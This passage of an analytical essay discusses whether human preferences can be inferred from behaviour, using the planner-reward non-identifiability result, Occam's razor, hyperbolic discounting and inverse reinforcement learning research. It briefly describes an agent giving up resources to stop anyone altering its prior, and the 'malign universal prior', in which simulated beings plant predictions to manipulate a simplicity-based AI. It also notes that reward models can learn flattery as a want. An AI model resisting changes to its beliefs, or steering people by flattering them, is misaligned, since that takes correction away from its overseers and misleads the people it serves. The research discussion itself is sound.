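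or about $10^{54}$ to 1 in favour of the degenerate pair. A real person's policy would take far more than 1,000 bits, but only the difference in length affects the odds, and watching the man for longer doesn't change them. The clause about the solar system drifting through absolute space lost in the same way, but an astronomer could drop it without losing anything useful. The extra 180 bits in the intended pair include the information that the man is short-sighted.

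The figure of 1,020 bits for the degenerate pair is a reasonable guess, because that pair needs only the policy and a short wrapper. The figure of 1,200 for the intended pair has much less support. A compatible pair can't be much shorter than the policy, since running the pair produces the policy, but the propositions allow the intended pair to take only 1,000 bits. The odds would then be $2^{20}$, or about a million to one, in its favour. To conclude that simplicity favours the degenerate pair, one must also claim that the intended pair is a good deal longer.

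### Why the intended pair might be longer

Armstrong and Mindermann make that further claim as Conjecture 9: the complexity of a reasonable pair is not close to the minimum among compatible pairs. They don't prove it, and they describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and they think anyone with such a definition would probably have solved the problem already. Critics of the paper have mostly challenged this conjecture.

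The first of their three arguments is that human error is more complicated than it seems. They take the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls someone's judgment towards it. In Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, the anchors were sometimes taken from people's social security numbers. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* describes how this worked in one study. The researchers sold computer equipment, wine, chocolates and books to postgraduate business students. They first asked whether each student would buy a product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of the student's own number, which is close to random. Discover's *Predictably Irrational, behavioral economics in 13 chapters* gives the average bids for some of the products:

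| Product | Average bid, lowest digits | Average bid, highest digits | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 0.42 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 0.32 |

Writing down a planner takes more than knowing that anchoring exists. Armstrong and Mindermann ask why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, why the percentages are what they are, and how strongly it affects each individual. A reasonable pair must include these details for every situation, because anyone who has the pair can calculate the person's regret in that situation. The three degenerate pairs include none of them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging irrationality to social skills, which seem easy to people but are very hard to write as an algorithm.

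Later evidence weakens this example. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports no anchoring effect when people make real purchases. If that is right, a planner for anchoring must also account for whether the person expects to pay, so the argument doesn't depend on every detail of the original experiment being correct.

The argument has a larger gap. The policy already includes what each student would bid after seeing each number, so accounting for those bids doesn't make a pair longer than the policy. The policy doesn't include how much a keyboard is really worth to the student, which might be $16, $56 or something in between. A short rule could settle this for every product at once, for example by taking the bid the student would make with no number in mind. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise that complexity alone isn't enough, and that the question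 is whether a reasonable pair needs information *additional* to the policy.

Their second argument is that it does, because people's judgments about rationality depend on who is judging. They cite Joan Miller's 1984 finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people's answers conflict with standard decision theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions can change what people say they value. A particular pair therefore contains information about the culture, personality and recent history of the person who drew it up. Armstrong and Mindermann add that asking people to judge their own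 rationality doesn't avoid this, because that judgment can change too.

This is the most direct of the three arguments. Suppose reasonable people could disagree about 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the embarrassed man's fear of looking foolish counts as something he wants. If the answers follow no pattern, recording one set of them takes 180 bits on top of the policy. But if they mostly follow from a few principles, recording them could take far fewer bits, and the argument includes no estimate of how many.

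The third argument is that people have tried for thousands of years, without success, to find a simple way of getting from behaviour to a reasonable account of wants and errors. Economists often use revealed preference, which assumes that people want what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a rough approximation, but point out that people who fail to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. John Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree, but it is too loosely defined to serve as an algorithm. Armstrong and Mindermann call this record of failure indicative, but not a proof. It is also weak evidence that the program would have to be long, since a short program can be very hard to find.

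*Preferences and biases, the information argument* later restated the conjecture more simply, saying that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy. A reader doubted this, because behaviour contains much detail unrelated to what anyone believes or wants, and modelling people as agents is normally a simplification. The author answered that "humans are always fully rational and always take the action they want" also explains all behaviour, and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. This mostly restates the conjecture rather than defending it. A better reply would be that a compatible pair must reproduce the policy exactly. A simplified model of someone's wants and biases can be much shorter than the policy, but it will sometimes predict the wrong action, so it isn't compatible.

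Later papers cite the result as settled. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour alone, and Schwarzer and colleagues write that a bias towards simplicity is not enough to recover them in general. The first claim needs only Theorem 1. The second would mostly hold without the conjecture, because Propositions 7 and 8 show that the intended pair is never more than $c$ bits simpler than its reverse or a degenerate pair, and a difference that small may depend on the choice of language.

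### Charging for running time

The pair $(p_g, R_\pi)$ looks inefficient. To find the best action in a state, the greedy planner needs the reward for every action, and each reward requires another run of the program that computes the policy. A prior that penalises slow programs might therefore seem to favour the intended pair. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider Levin's measure and a harsher one, which adds the running time itself rather than its logarithm.

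Proposition 10 states that neither measure helps against $(p_\pi, 0)$. The indifferent planner never uses its reward function, so running it takes about as long as running the policy's own program. For the other two degenerate pairs, the proposition also assumes that a planner can receive a reward function's source code, not only its values. A version of the greedy planner can then check whether the code has the form "run the policy, and give 1 if the action matches" and, if so, run the policy once and take the action it gives. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof.

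The extra assumption matters less under Levin's measure. With two actions, the greedy planner runs the policy twice, which adds about 1 bit. With a thousand actions, the repeated runs add about 10 bits. Under the harsher measure, those runs could add far more than the length of the program.

A speed prior, which takes running time into account, might lead an AI to give up "humans simply follow physics" for a faster model. But if the faster program produces the same policy, someone can put it inside the indifferent planner and attach the same reward of zero, so the AI would learn nothing more about what the man wants.

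Other ways of measuring simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours $(p_\pi, 0)$, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the two pairs with greedy and anti-greedy planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But one could then use the indifferent planner on rainy and snowy mornings and the greedy one on grey and clear mornings. This would divide the policy between planner and reward function without revealing what the man wants.

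Machine-learning researchers usually prevent overfitting with regularisation, a penalty on complicated models. Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's post in a series on learning values, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every form of regularisation, though he still considers it suggestive.

### Would a few obvious constraints be enough?

Nobody would seriously attribute these degenerate pairs to a person, which suggests that a few common-sense constraints might exclude them. A reader who commented on Armstrong's post gave the example of picking up a knife in the kitchen that morning and making a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves instead. The reversed reward functions imply that the reader wanted to stab themselves, and the constant one implies that they didn't care. The reader thought this one observation was enough to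 discard these reward functions.

Behaviour alone does not rule them out, since each comes with a planner that produces the sandwich. The reader was adding the assumption that what someone does in an easy case is what they want. Armstrong did not object to this and agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject. But he thought that there were very many others, that many of them would be simpler than the reasonable one, R(0), and that excluding them all would take a huge amount of information. He said that adding what the reader saw as clear examples was really "hand-crafting R(0) in totality".

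The reader answered that each test removes many harmful reward functions at once, so a much lower proportion must remain, and asked why that wasn't good enough. A result from Cross and colleagues suggests one reason. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible states. People rate three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains crash, at 0. The agent's ratings are the same except that it gives the crash a 1, so if it is powerful enough to bring about whatever it rates highest, it crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if a world has finitely many states and people rate none of them as perfect, a value function that differs from theirs in a single state can be catastrophic in this way. The theorem shows only that such functions exist, and a learning method might rarely find one, but agreement on almost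 every example still doesn't guarantee safety.

Armstrong tried to narrow the disagreement to two statements. The first was that a few obvious constraints rule out many reward functions, including the ones in his post. The second was that such constraints are not enough to get a safe or reasonable reward function. The reader accepted the first and rejected the second. Armstrong said he would have no confidence in such constraints until he saw them written out, and that he expected them to look harder the more explicit they became.

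The reader then wrote some out. Given a set of things people did and a set of things they could have done but didn't, the proposal scores each planner-reward pair on four terms:

1. how well the planner and reward function together predict the behaviour;
2. how well the reward function predicts it without the planner, by giving high rewards to what people did and low rewards to what they didn't do;
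3. how simple the planner is;
4. how simple the reward function is.

The first and last terms get large weights, and a machine-learning system searches for the pair with the best total.

The umbrella man shows where this could go wrong. He leaves the umbrella on grey mornings, so the second term improves if the reward function rewards leaving it. This favours the embarrassed man over the short-sighted one and, more generally, favours treating any common mistake as a want. The degenerate reward function $R_\pi$ does perfectly on this term because it gives 1 to everything he does and 0 to everything else. The fourth term penalises $R_\pi$ for containing the whole policy and could exclude it if weighted heavily enough. But whether the grey morning counts as a mistake would then depend on weights that someone has to choose.

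Another reader suggested requiring the planner to be quick to compute and to score much better than random on the reward function, but added that this tends to pick out simple subgoals. Someone asked in reply what would follow if people's actions were, for reasons nobody yet understands, making the future worse than random actions would. An AI that assumed people do better than random would then have to conclude that they preferred the worse future.

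Constraints can also use changes in behaviour over time. A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* imagined a toddler choosing between a cupcake and a cricket. The toddler eats the cricket and cries, but an observer can't tell from this alone what it wants. If by the fiftieth try it reliably picks the cupcake and smiles, an observer who assumes that people learn from experience can infer that it prefers the cupcake, and can then treat crying and smiling as evidence of what it wants too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies a formal version of this idea. Unlike most earlier work, it allows the person's policy to change over time and doesn't assume that the person is already close to optimal.

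The umbrella man has presumably had many grey mornings to learn from. If he still leaves the umbrella at home after ten years, an observer who assumes he has learned by now will conclude that he prefers to go without it and classify him as embarrassed. An observer who thinks some people never learn to plan for the weather can still call him short-sighted.

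## The objection that the same proof would defeat physics

Physicists explain the history of the world by splitting it into initial conditions and laws that turn each state into the next. Kokotajlo based his objection on the parallel between this split and the split of a policy into a planner and a reward function. If $C$ stands for the initial conditions, $L$ for the laws and $E$ for the whole sequence of events, then $L(C) = E$, just as $p(R) = \pi$ for a planner $p$, a reward function $R$ and a policy $\pi$. He argues that what Armstrong and Mindermann say about splitting a policy applies equally to splitting a history.

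A toy universe might consist of a single number that changes once a second, from 3 to 6 to 12 to 24. The natural account is that the number starts at 3 and doubles every second. But someone could put the whole history into the law, so that the universe begins with nothing and the law is "3, 6, 12 and 24 happen". Or they could put it all into the initial conditions and add a law that changes nothing. Kokotajlo describes the same two degenerate ways to split our universe into laws and initial conditions.

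Neither has to be much longer than the natural account, even if the history runs for a billion seconds. Instead of listing a billion numbers, the law can say "the events are whatever you get by starting at 3 and doubling". This adds only a short wrapper to the natural account, just as the degenerate planner-reward pairs add only a short wrapper to the policy.

All three accounts fit the history perfectly, but they disagree about what would have happened if the universe had begun differently.

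| Account | Initial conditions | Law | If it had begun at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3 | Double every second | 5, 10, 20, 40 |
| All in the law | Nothing | 3, 6, 12 and 24 happen | 3, 6, 12, 24 |
| All in the initial conditions | 3, 6, 12, 24 | Change nothing | 5, 6, 12, 24 |

Kokotajlo imagines asking an AI scientist whether anyone would have launched a nuclear weapon if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. If the AI had put all of history into the law, it would change the conditions, find that the same events followed, and report that posting the codes would have been harmless. So if Occam's razor fails for people because competing descriptions are nearly equal in length, it seems to fail for physics too, with serious consequences.

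### If the intended pair were the shortest

Kokotajlo accepts the proof that the degenerate pairs are almost as short as the shortest compatible pair. But the razor selects the shortest pair, and a degenerate pair has to contain some way of generating the policy. The shortest way might be to run the intended planner on the intended reward function, which he calls the **Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis**. If the hypothesis is true, each degenerate pair is the intended pair with something added.

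If the intended pair takes 1,000 bits and a degenerate pair takes 1,020, the odds are $2^{20}$ to one, or about a million to one, in favour of the intended pair. When the intended pair took 1,200 bits, the odds were $2^{180}$ to one against it. The propositions about degenerate pairs are true in both cases, so the result for people depends on Conjecture 9, which claims that the intended pair is well above the minimum length. Kokotajlo answers each of the three arguments for this conjecture.

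Armstrong and Mindermann argue that human error is intricate, so any reasonable account of it must be long. Kokotajlo replies that the policy is long too, since it comes from a messy neural network in a very varied world, and only the difference between the two lengths matters. The laws of physics probably fill at least a page of code, and nobody concludes that we can't find them with Occam's razor.

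They also argue that a reasonable pair contains information that the policy lacks. Kokotajlo agrees, but denies that this makes the pair longer. Someone who knew the complete history of the world still couldn't tell whether its laws contained a double negation, or a clause that creates infinite energy in an interaction that never occurs. A particular set of laws settles such questions, and in that sense contains more information than the history does, but it may still be the shortest program that generates the history.

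People have long failed to find a method for separating wants from errors, and he responds that physicists haven't finished their work either. This is his weakest answer. Armstrong replied that every physical theory he knows of clearly separates laws from initial conditions, even though none of them is complete. Outside narrow tasks such as choosing a route, nobody has an equally clear way to separate a person's wants from their mistakes.

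A standard result in algorithmic information theory shows exactly where the two sides disagree. For any pair compatible with a policy $\pi$,

$$K(p,R) = K(\pi) + K(p,R \mid \pi^{*}) + O(1)$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the shortest program for the policy, and the middle term on the right is the number of extra bits needed to get from that program to the pair. If the shortest program works by running the intended planner on the intended reward, the extra bits only have to mark where one ends and the other begins. The illustrative figures put the extra information at 200 bits if Conjecture 9 is true and close to zero if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is.

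### Physicists' questions and a helper's question

Armstrong's main reply was that physicists are trying to predict what happens, including what would happen in circumstances that never arise. This corresponds to finding a person's policy, and separating that policy into wants and errors is a further step. He argued that physicists with unlimited data and reasoning power could solve their problem, but someone with the same advantages studying a person would still have to decide what counted as a mistake.

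His post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. The angel theory is less probable because angels could push particles in many other ways. But the two theories make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the odds between them, and an engineer could use either. Readers of Kokotajlo's argument raised the real example of the interpretations of quantum mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results.

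Two accounts of what a person wants can also make the same predictions but call for different help. One reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. They may want the coffee, or they may wish they drank less but be unable to wake up without it, in which case an AI should help them cut down. The reader added that, because people who try heroin go on to act as if they want it, an AI might infer that everyone wants heroin and that not having tried it is a mistake.

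A commenter on the post noted that an agent who cared about angels might act differently depending on which theory it believed, and would give up resources to stop anyone from altering its prior, even though the alteration wouldn't change any of its predictions. Physics and preferences therefore differ partly because of what people care about, because hardly anyone needs to know whether angels push the planets, but anyone who wants to help a person needs to know what that person wants.

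Kokotajlo replied that physicists need more than predictions. Even if they knew every event that would happen, they would still want to separate laws from initial conditions to answer questions like the one about the launch codes. Some readers doubted that answering such questions required this separation. One suggested giving a Solomonoff predictor all the data so far, followed by a video of someone posting the codes, and asking it to predict what came next. Another said that every experiment already answers a "what if" question. Kokotajlo replied that an experiment shows only what actually happens.

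He is right that a bare record of events doesn't answer counterfactual questions, but his parallel compares that record with a complete policy. The umbrella man's policy has an entry for every situation, including those he will never meet, whereas $E$ contains only what happened. The physical counterpart of the policy would be a table listing everything that would follow from each possible starting state. Anyone with that table could look up what happens in the one-number universe if it begins at 5, however its actual history is divided, but someone with the man's complete policy still wouldn't know whether to remind him about his umbrella on a grey morning.

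Real physicists have no such table and must work from part of $E$, so Kokotajlo's parallel fits their work better than Armstrong allowed. But as another reader pointed out, $E$ contains many instances of the law. In the one-number universe, the law turns 3 into 6, 6 into 12, and 12 into 24. A planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy, and the umbrella man provides only one policy, with a reward function that can't be observed directly. Testing an account of his planner in the same way would require giving him different wants and seeing what he did.

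Watching other people doesn't supply the missing information, because nobody can observe their reward functions either. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, writes that the result still holds for the policies of all humans taken together. For example, everyone might share the greedy planner, while each person's reward function gives them a point for doing whatever they do.

### Do the mistakes take extra bits?

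Armstrong also argued that the intended pair must be longer because it encodes which acts are biases. Unlike the degenerate pairs, it assigns the umbrella man different losses on different mornings. A program for it must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that generates both the policy and the full list of losses.

He compared this to two compressed files that each unpack into the same picture and a second image. The second image is small and blank in one file, and large and complicated in the other. The file with the complicated image has to be larger if that image is even slightly independent of the picture.

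Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the list of losses isn't independent of the policy, because the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and reward function that determine them. For example, a photograph and its negative both look complicated, but a file that holds the photograph needs only one more short instruction to hold both. Armstrong accepted that the policy might generate the biases in some simple way, but he thought the failure to find one was evidence against it. This is a fair point, but it repeats the argument from past failure, and the comparison with files doesn't strengthen it.

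In the same exchange, Armstrong suggested a way to measure how much extra information the biases require. If $n$ programs up to a certain length all generate the policy, picking out the one that also gives the right biases takes at most $\log_2 n$ bits. For a thousand programs, that is only about 10 bits. A gap of 200 bits would require about $2^{200}$ programs.

Better evidence for Conjecture 9 comes from disagreements between people. Two friends of the embarrassed man may know exactly what he does and still disagree about whether his fear of looking foolish is a want or a weakness. Their accounts are different pairs, and unless both are equally long, at most one can be the shortest. The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis therefore implies that program length could settle their disagreement, perhaps with a difference of only 5 bits.

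Kokotajlo is open to using simplicity to decide at least some cases of this kind. He imagines a person who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously, and gives to ineffective charities. We could say the person wants to help the poor and add a separate excuse for each fact, or we could say the person wants to be seen, and to see themselves, as someone who cares. The second account is much simpler, and Kokotajlo thinks people who accept it for that reason are using something like Occam's razor to infer what the person wants.

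People probably do reason this way, but they start from a short list of accounts. Nobody considers the account that the donor wants to do exactly what they do. Anyone who compares only the sincere donor with the vain one has already excluded such degenerate accounts on grounds other than simplicity.

### The reversed pair

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function poses a more direct problem for the hypothesis. The resulting pair is about as short as the original, so even if the intended pair is among the shortest, the razor gives little basis for distinguishing what a person wants from the exact opposite.

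Suppose the intended pair takes 1,000 bits and its reverse takes 1,002. Ignoring all other pairs, the intended reward function $R$ gets a probability of 80 per cent and $-R$ gets 20 per cent. An AI that maximised the average of the two would be maximising

$$0.8R + 0.2(-R) = 0.6R$$

and so would act exactly as if it were certain of $R$. But in a language where the reversed pair was 2 bits shorter, the average would be $-0.6R$, and the AI would do everything it could to make the person's life worse. Two bits either way is well within what a choice of notation can change.

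Kokotajlo replied that if this were a good argument, it would make Occam's razor useless everywhere, because any theory has a bizarre version that inverts some of its parts and then inverts them back. Armstrong answered that the razor works in other subjects, which he took to show that preferences are different. Neither explained why such reversals would be a problem for inferring preferences but not for other subjects.

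The explanation seems to be that physicists use both halves of their theory together. If they called the electron's charge positive and the proton's negative, and changed every other sign to match, they would get the same answer to every question, including counterfactual ones. But an assistant takes the reward function out of the pair and maximises it with its own planner. If it takes $-R$ from the reversed pair, its planner doesn't cancel the minus sign. Kokotajlo's twin theories therefore cause no problem in physics, but Armstrong's reversed pair is still a problem for anyone who wants to act on the reward.

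The problem is small in the sense that one extra bit of information is enough to fix a sign. Armstrong similarly conceded that two bits would rule out the degenerate pairs, but he expected many other pairs almost as bad to remain. He objected to relying on a few obvious constraints for the same reason.

Another commenter argued that if $N$ splits are all about as short as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the very shortest is about $1/N$. Kokotajlo objected that the razor's selection isn't random, because a rival made by adding a twist to the correct theory will be slightly longer than that theory and so won't be selected.

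The count alone proves little, because it assumes that the correct split is no more likely than any other to be the shortest. The commenter had a further reason for this assumption. In physics, a simple rule probably works the same way whatever the starting state, so with unlimited data the correct account might well be the simplest. But the commenter would be "astonished" if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. Evidence about brains could support or undermine this view.

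### Short programs from strange universes

Kokotajlo doubts his own hypothesis, at least if program length is all that matters. He imagines a universe with fairly simple deterministic laws, unlike ours, in which intelligent beings evolve. They simulate many other universes, including ours, and write one person's complete policy somewhere in huge flaming letters. The program "run this universe until you find the flaming letters, then read them out" generates that person's policy, and that program might be very short.

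The letters have to be easy to find because the program must include directions for finding them. Suppose the laws of the other universe take 16,000 bits, which was Hutter's lower estimate for ours, and the directions take 1,000. A program of 17,000 bits would then replace a description of a brain that can store around $8 \times 10^{15}$ bits. A program that specifies our own universe and the person's location in it might also be short, but beings who want their message found can make it much easier to locate than the person is.

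This is a version of the argument that the universal prior is "malign". In the usual form, the beings work out that someone elsewhere makes important decisions with a simplicity prior, and they write the letters to influence those decisions. They can publish a correct record until their program has a high weight, then change one prediction to suit themselves. They couldn't do this to an observer who already had the complete policy, because any false entry would rule out their program. But the program would still beat the intended pair without containing any account of what the person wants.

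Kokotajlo therefore thinks that something more like a speed prior is appropriate for finding the mechanisms of a finite mind. The umbrella man decides at his door within seconds, whereas the program with the flaming letters has to run a universe first. But a speed prior that adds only the logarithm of running time doesn't help much. If the other universe takes $10^{150}$ steps to produce the letters, the penalty is about 498 bits, which is small compared with the size of a brain. The harsher measure in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, which adds the running time itself, would eliminate the program. It would not eliminate the reversed pair, because that runs as fast as the original.

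Kokotajlo has another doubt that no prior would remove. Better theories of the brain will probably explain behaviour with new concepts, and the shortest program for a person may have many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to decide which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. He thinks this decision may depend on subjective or philosophical questions, in which case Occam's razor would be insufficient even if it found the right program.

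### What would settle the hypothesis

Nobody can prove that a program for a human policy is the shortest, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The hypothesis is probably true of some simpler agents, apart from the problem of the sign. A traditional chess program scores positions and searches for moves that lead to good ones. The code for scoring and searching is far shorter than a table listing the program's move in every position, and it is hard to see how a program without those two parts could be shorter still. Whether people resemble the chess program in this respect is an empirical question.

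One way to investigate it would be to compare models of human behaviour that have separate terms for values and errors with models that don't. Centaur, the adapted language model, has no such terms, while many of the specialised models it outperformed do. Its lead of 64 per cent to 57 saves roughly 0.17 bits per choice, or fewer than 2 million bits over the 10.7 million choices in the data set. At 16 bits each, Centaur's 70 billion parameters take up about a trillion bits. The two-part code would therefore be shorter with the specialised models on this data. This supports Kokotajlo only weakly, because each specialised model covers a narrow task, and over a record of whole lives Centaur might save more bits than its parameters take up.

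One reader thought that what people say about themselves would rule out the degenerate pairs. Someone who says "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now" seems to give information about the split itself. But Armstrong points out that a statement is another act to explain. A dishonest politician's speech shows only what the politician chose to say, and an AI that took everyone to be fully rational could treat every confession of weakness as just something the person chose to say. A statement is evidence of what someone wants only if the observer already assumes that people often mean what they say.

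Armstrong describes an optimistic case in which people label a few examples, such as "the anchoring bias, as illustrated in this scenario, is a bias". From these, the AI learns roughly what a preference is, and can then use psychology papers, fiction and everything else people have written as evidence of what people want. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. For example, he thinks anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, and that a moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. An AI would then need new labels whenever it reached an area the old ones didn't cover.

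The number of labels roughly measures the extra information the two sides disagree about. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit. If a short learning program were given everyone's policies and 200 labels, and could then sort all other acts into wants and mistakes as people would, the intended pair would need at most about 200 bits beyond the policies and the program. If the program kept needing more labels, that would be evidence for Conjecture 9, though a better program might need fewer.

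Kokotajlo's hypothesis could be false even in the optimistic case. If the intended pair were just 20 bits longer than a degenerate one, a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pair by about a million to one. But a person could supply those 20 bits of information by answering 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, which might take a few minutes.

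## Inferring the preferences of a walker who gives in to a doughnut shop

People who build IRL systems don't search through every planner-reward pair. They assume a planner in advance, which leaves only the reward function to find. Most of them assume **noisy rationality**, which means that people take better actions exponentially more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. In state $s$, a noisily rational person takes action $a$ with probability

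$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking $a$, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, the person almost always takes the best action. If it is very large, they choose more or less at random.

The program starts with a guess at the reward function. It calculates $Q$ for that guess, works out how often a noisily rational person would take each action, and compares the result with the record. If a driver used more motorways than the guess predicts, the program raises the reward for motorways and tries again. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced this approach in 2008. Rawat and Rust report that it predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took on trips held back for testing. Earlier methods looked for a reward function under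 which the recorded behaviour scored higher than every alternative by a fixed margin, which makes little sense if the record contains mistakes.

People who use the formula disagree about whether the randomness consists of mistakes. Economists usually assume that the driver always picks the best route but has reasons the observer can't see, such as an errand on the way. Many machine-learning researchers instead write the model as if people placed some value on varying what they do. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that both accounts give exactly the same probabilities under the usual assumption about how the hidden reasons vary. No record of the driver's routes could then show which account is right, or whether the odd choices were mistakes.

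The same formula appears in the training of language models, where people compare two answers and a reward model learns to score them. In Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, it goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards of the two options, the chance that a person prefers the first is

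$$\frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1} + e^{G_2}}$$

If people choose the first of two answers 90 per cent of the time, the reward model scores it $\ln 9$ (about 2.2) higher than the other and treats the remaining 10 per cent of choices as noise. If most people chose that answer because it flattered them, but would reject that reason on reflection, the model would still count flattery as something they want.

### Ten points now and twenty points later

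The following example uses invented numbers. A man walks home along a street with a doughnut shop on it. A doughnut gives him +10 at once and −20 two steps later, when he feels sick. He is impatient and divides each value by one plus the number of steps until it arrives.

| Where he is | Pleasure | Sickness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the door | 10/1 = 10 | −20/3 = −6.7 | +3.3 |
| One step away | 10/2 = 5 | −20/4 = −5 | 0 |
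| Three steps away | 10/4 = 2.5 | −20/6 = −3.3 | −0.8 |
| No discounting | 10 | −20 | −10 |

The walker plans to avoid the shop when he is three steps away, but he goes in when he reaches the door, because the pleasure is now immediate while the sickness is still two steps off. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting.

The standard framework can't produce such a reversal, because it multiplies values by the same discount factor $\beta$ for every step of delay. From $d$ steps away, the doughnut would be worth

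$$10\beta^{d} - 20\beta^{d+2} = \beta^{d}(10 - 20\beta^{2})$$

The distance changes the size of this number but never its sign. A man with $\beta$ below about 0.71 would plan to eat the doughnut and then eat it. A man with a higher $\beta$ would plan to avoid it and walk past.

Suppose an observer sees the walker go into the shop nine times out of ten when he reaches the door, and assumes that he is noisily rational, with $\sigma = 1.5$ and no discounting. The observer would calculate that going in is worth $1.5 \times \ln 9 = 3.3$ more to him than walking past, and conclude that he wants doughnuts. An assistant who believed this would bring him one every day, leaving him 10 worse off each time.

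Allowing for noise does not protect the observer from this error. A noisily rational man who lost 10 by going in would do so only about one time in 790. Each time the walker goes in, the odds shift by a factor of about 700 towards the view that he wants the doughnut, so watching him for longer makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as a general weakness of assuming noisy rationality, because repeated mistakes of the same kind lead to wrong inferences.

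An observer who knows how the walker discounts can do better. Call the pleasure $x$ and the later sickness $y$. The walker goes in when he reaches the door, so $x > y/3$. If he also takes a longer street to avoid the shop when he is three steps away, then $x/4 < y/6$, so $y > 1.5x$. The sickness outweighs the pleasure, so the observer concludes that the walker is better off without doughnuts, but can't tell from these two choices how much better off, since many values of $x$ and $y$ satisfy both conditions.

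This conclusion is the more sensible one, but it assumes that the walker's impatience is part of his planner and that the undiscounted total is what he wants. Economists usually count a person's discount factor among their preferences, and an observer who did so here could say that the walker wants the doughnut when he is at the door but not when he is further away. Both interpretations are consistent with his behaviour.

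### Models of biased planners

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman worked on a very similar problem in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They simulated people walking through a small city with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Some walkers were "naive", meaning they assumed they would keep to their plans. A naive walker would set out for the café, pass a doughnut shop on the way and give in. "Sophisticated" walkers foresaw that they would give in, so they took a longer route to avoid the shop.

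The main clue is that the naive walker went to the farther of the two branches. If he had wanted a doughnut all along, he would have gone to the nearer one. A model that assumes rational planning can account for the longer walk only as noise or as a preference for one of two identical branches. Evans and colleagues instead used a program that weighed many combinations of preferences, beliefs and degrees of impatience by how well each explained the route. This program could infer that the walker preferred the café and had given in to temptation. They also showed the same kinds of choices to volunteers, who likewise explained them by systematic failings such as temptation and allowed for those failings when judging what the person liked.

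The volunteers' agreement is evidence that the model matches how people judge one another, as an intended pair should. It doesn't show that the program could have inferred temptation without help, because hyperbolic discounting was already on the list of possibilities it was given.

Later researchers have added to the list one item at a time. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a 2018 model by Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan of people who break a plan into smaller plans and err as a result. In 2020, Hoiles and colleagues studied YouTube comments with a model that includes a penalty for paying attention, and estimated that penalty together with the rewards. Rawat and Rust still wrote in 2026 that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly. They point out that AlphaZero can beat every human at chess, which shows that people are not perfect optimisers.

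If nobody can list every bias, a neural network might be able to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They simulated people with known biases, including naive and sophisticated versions of the impatient walker, moving around small grids. They then trained a network built to imitate planning to learn how each simulated person chose actions based on rewards.

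Shah and colleagues had to constrain the network, because otherwise it might have learned any planner-reward pair that fitted the data. In one version of the experiment, they gave it the true rewards on some of the grids, so that it could learn the planner from those and apply it to the others. In the other version, they gave it no rewards but started it from a nearly rational planner, assuming that people are not too far from rational.

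Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and using it instead of an exact one lost much more accuracy than learning the planner gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a practical method would have to combine learning with what people already know about human biases. Schwarzer and colleagues' work on supervised reward inference continues the version with known rewards.

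Both lines of work leave open how much harm a wrong planner does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2023) analyses mathematically how far a person's real behaviour can differ from what a method assumes before the inferred reward function leads to bad decisions. Roughly speaking, assuming noisy rationality still leads to the right decisions when the noise is modelled wrongly, as long as the action a person takes most often in each situation is a best one. But none of the standard models could tolerate a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to.

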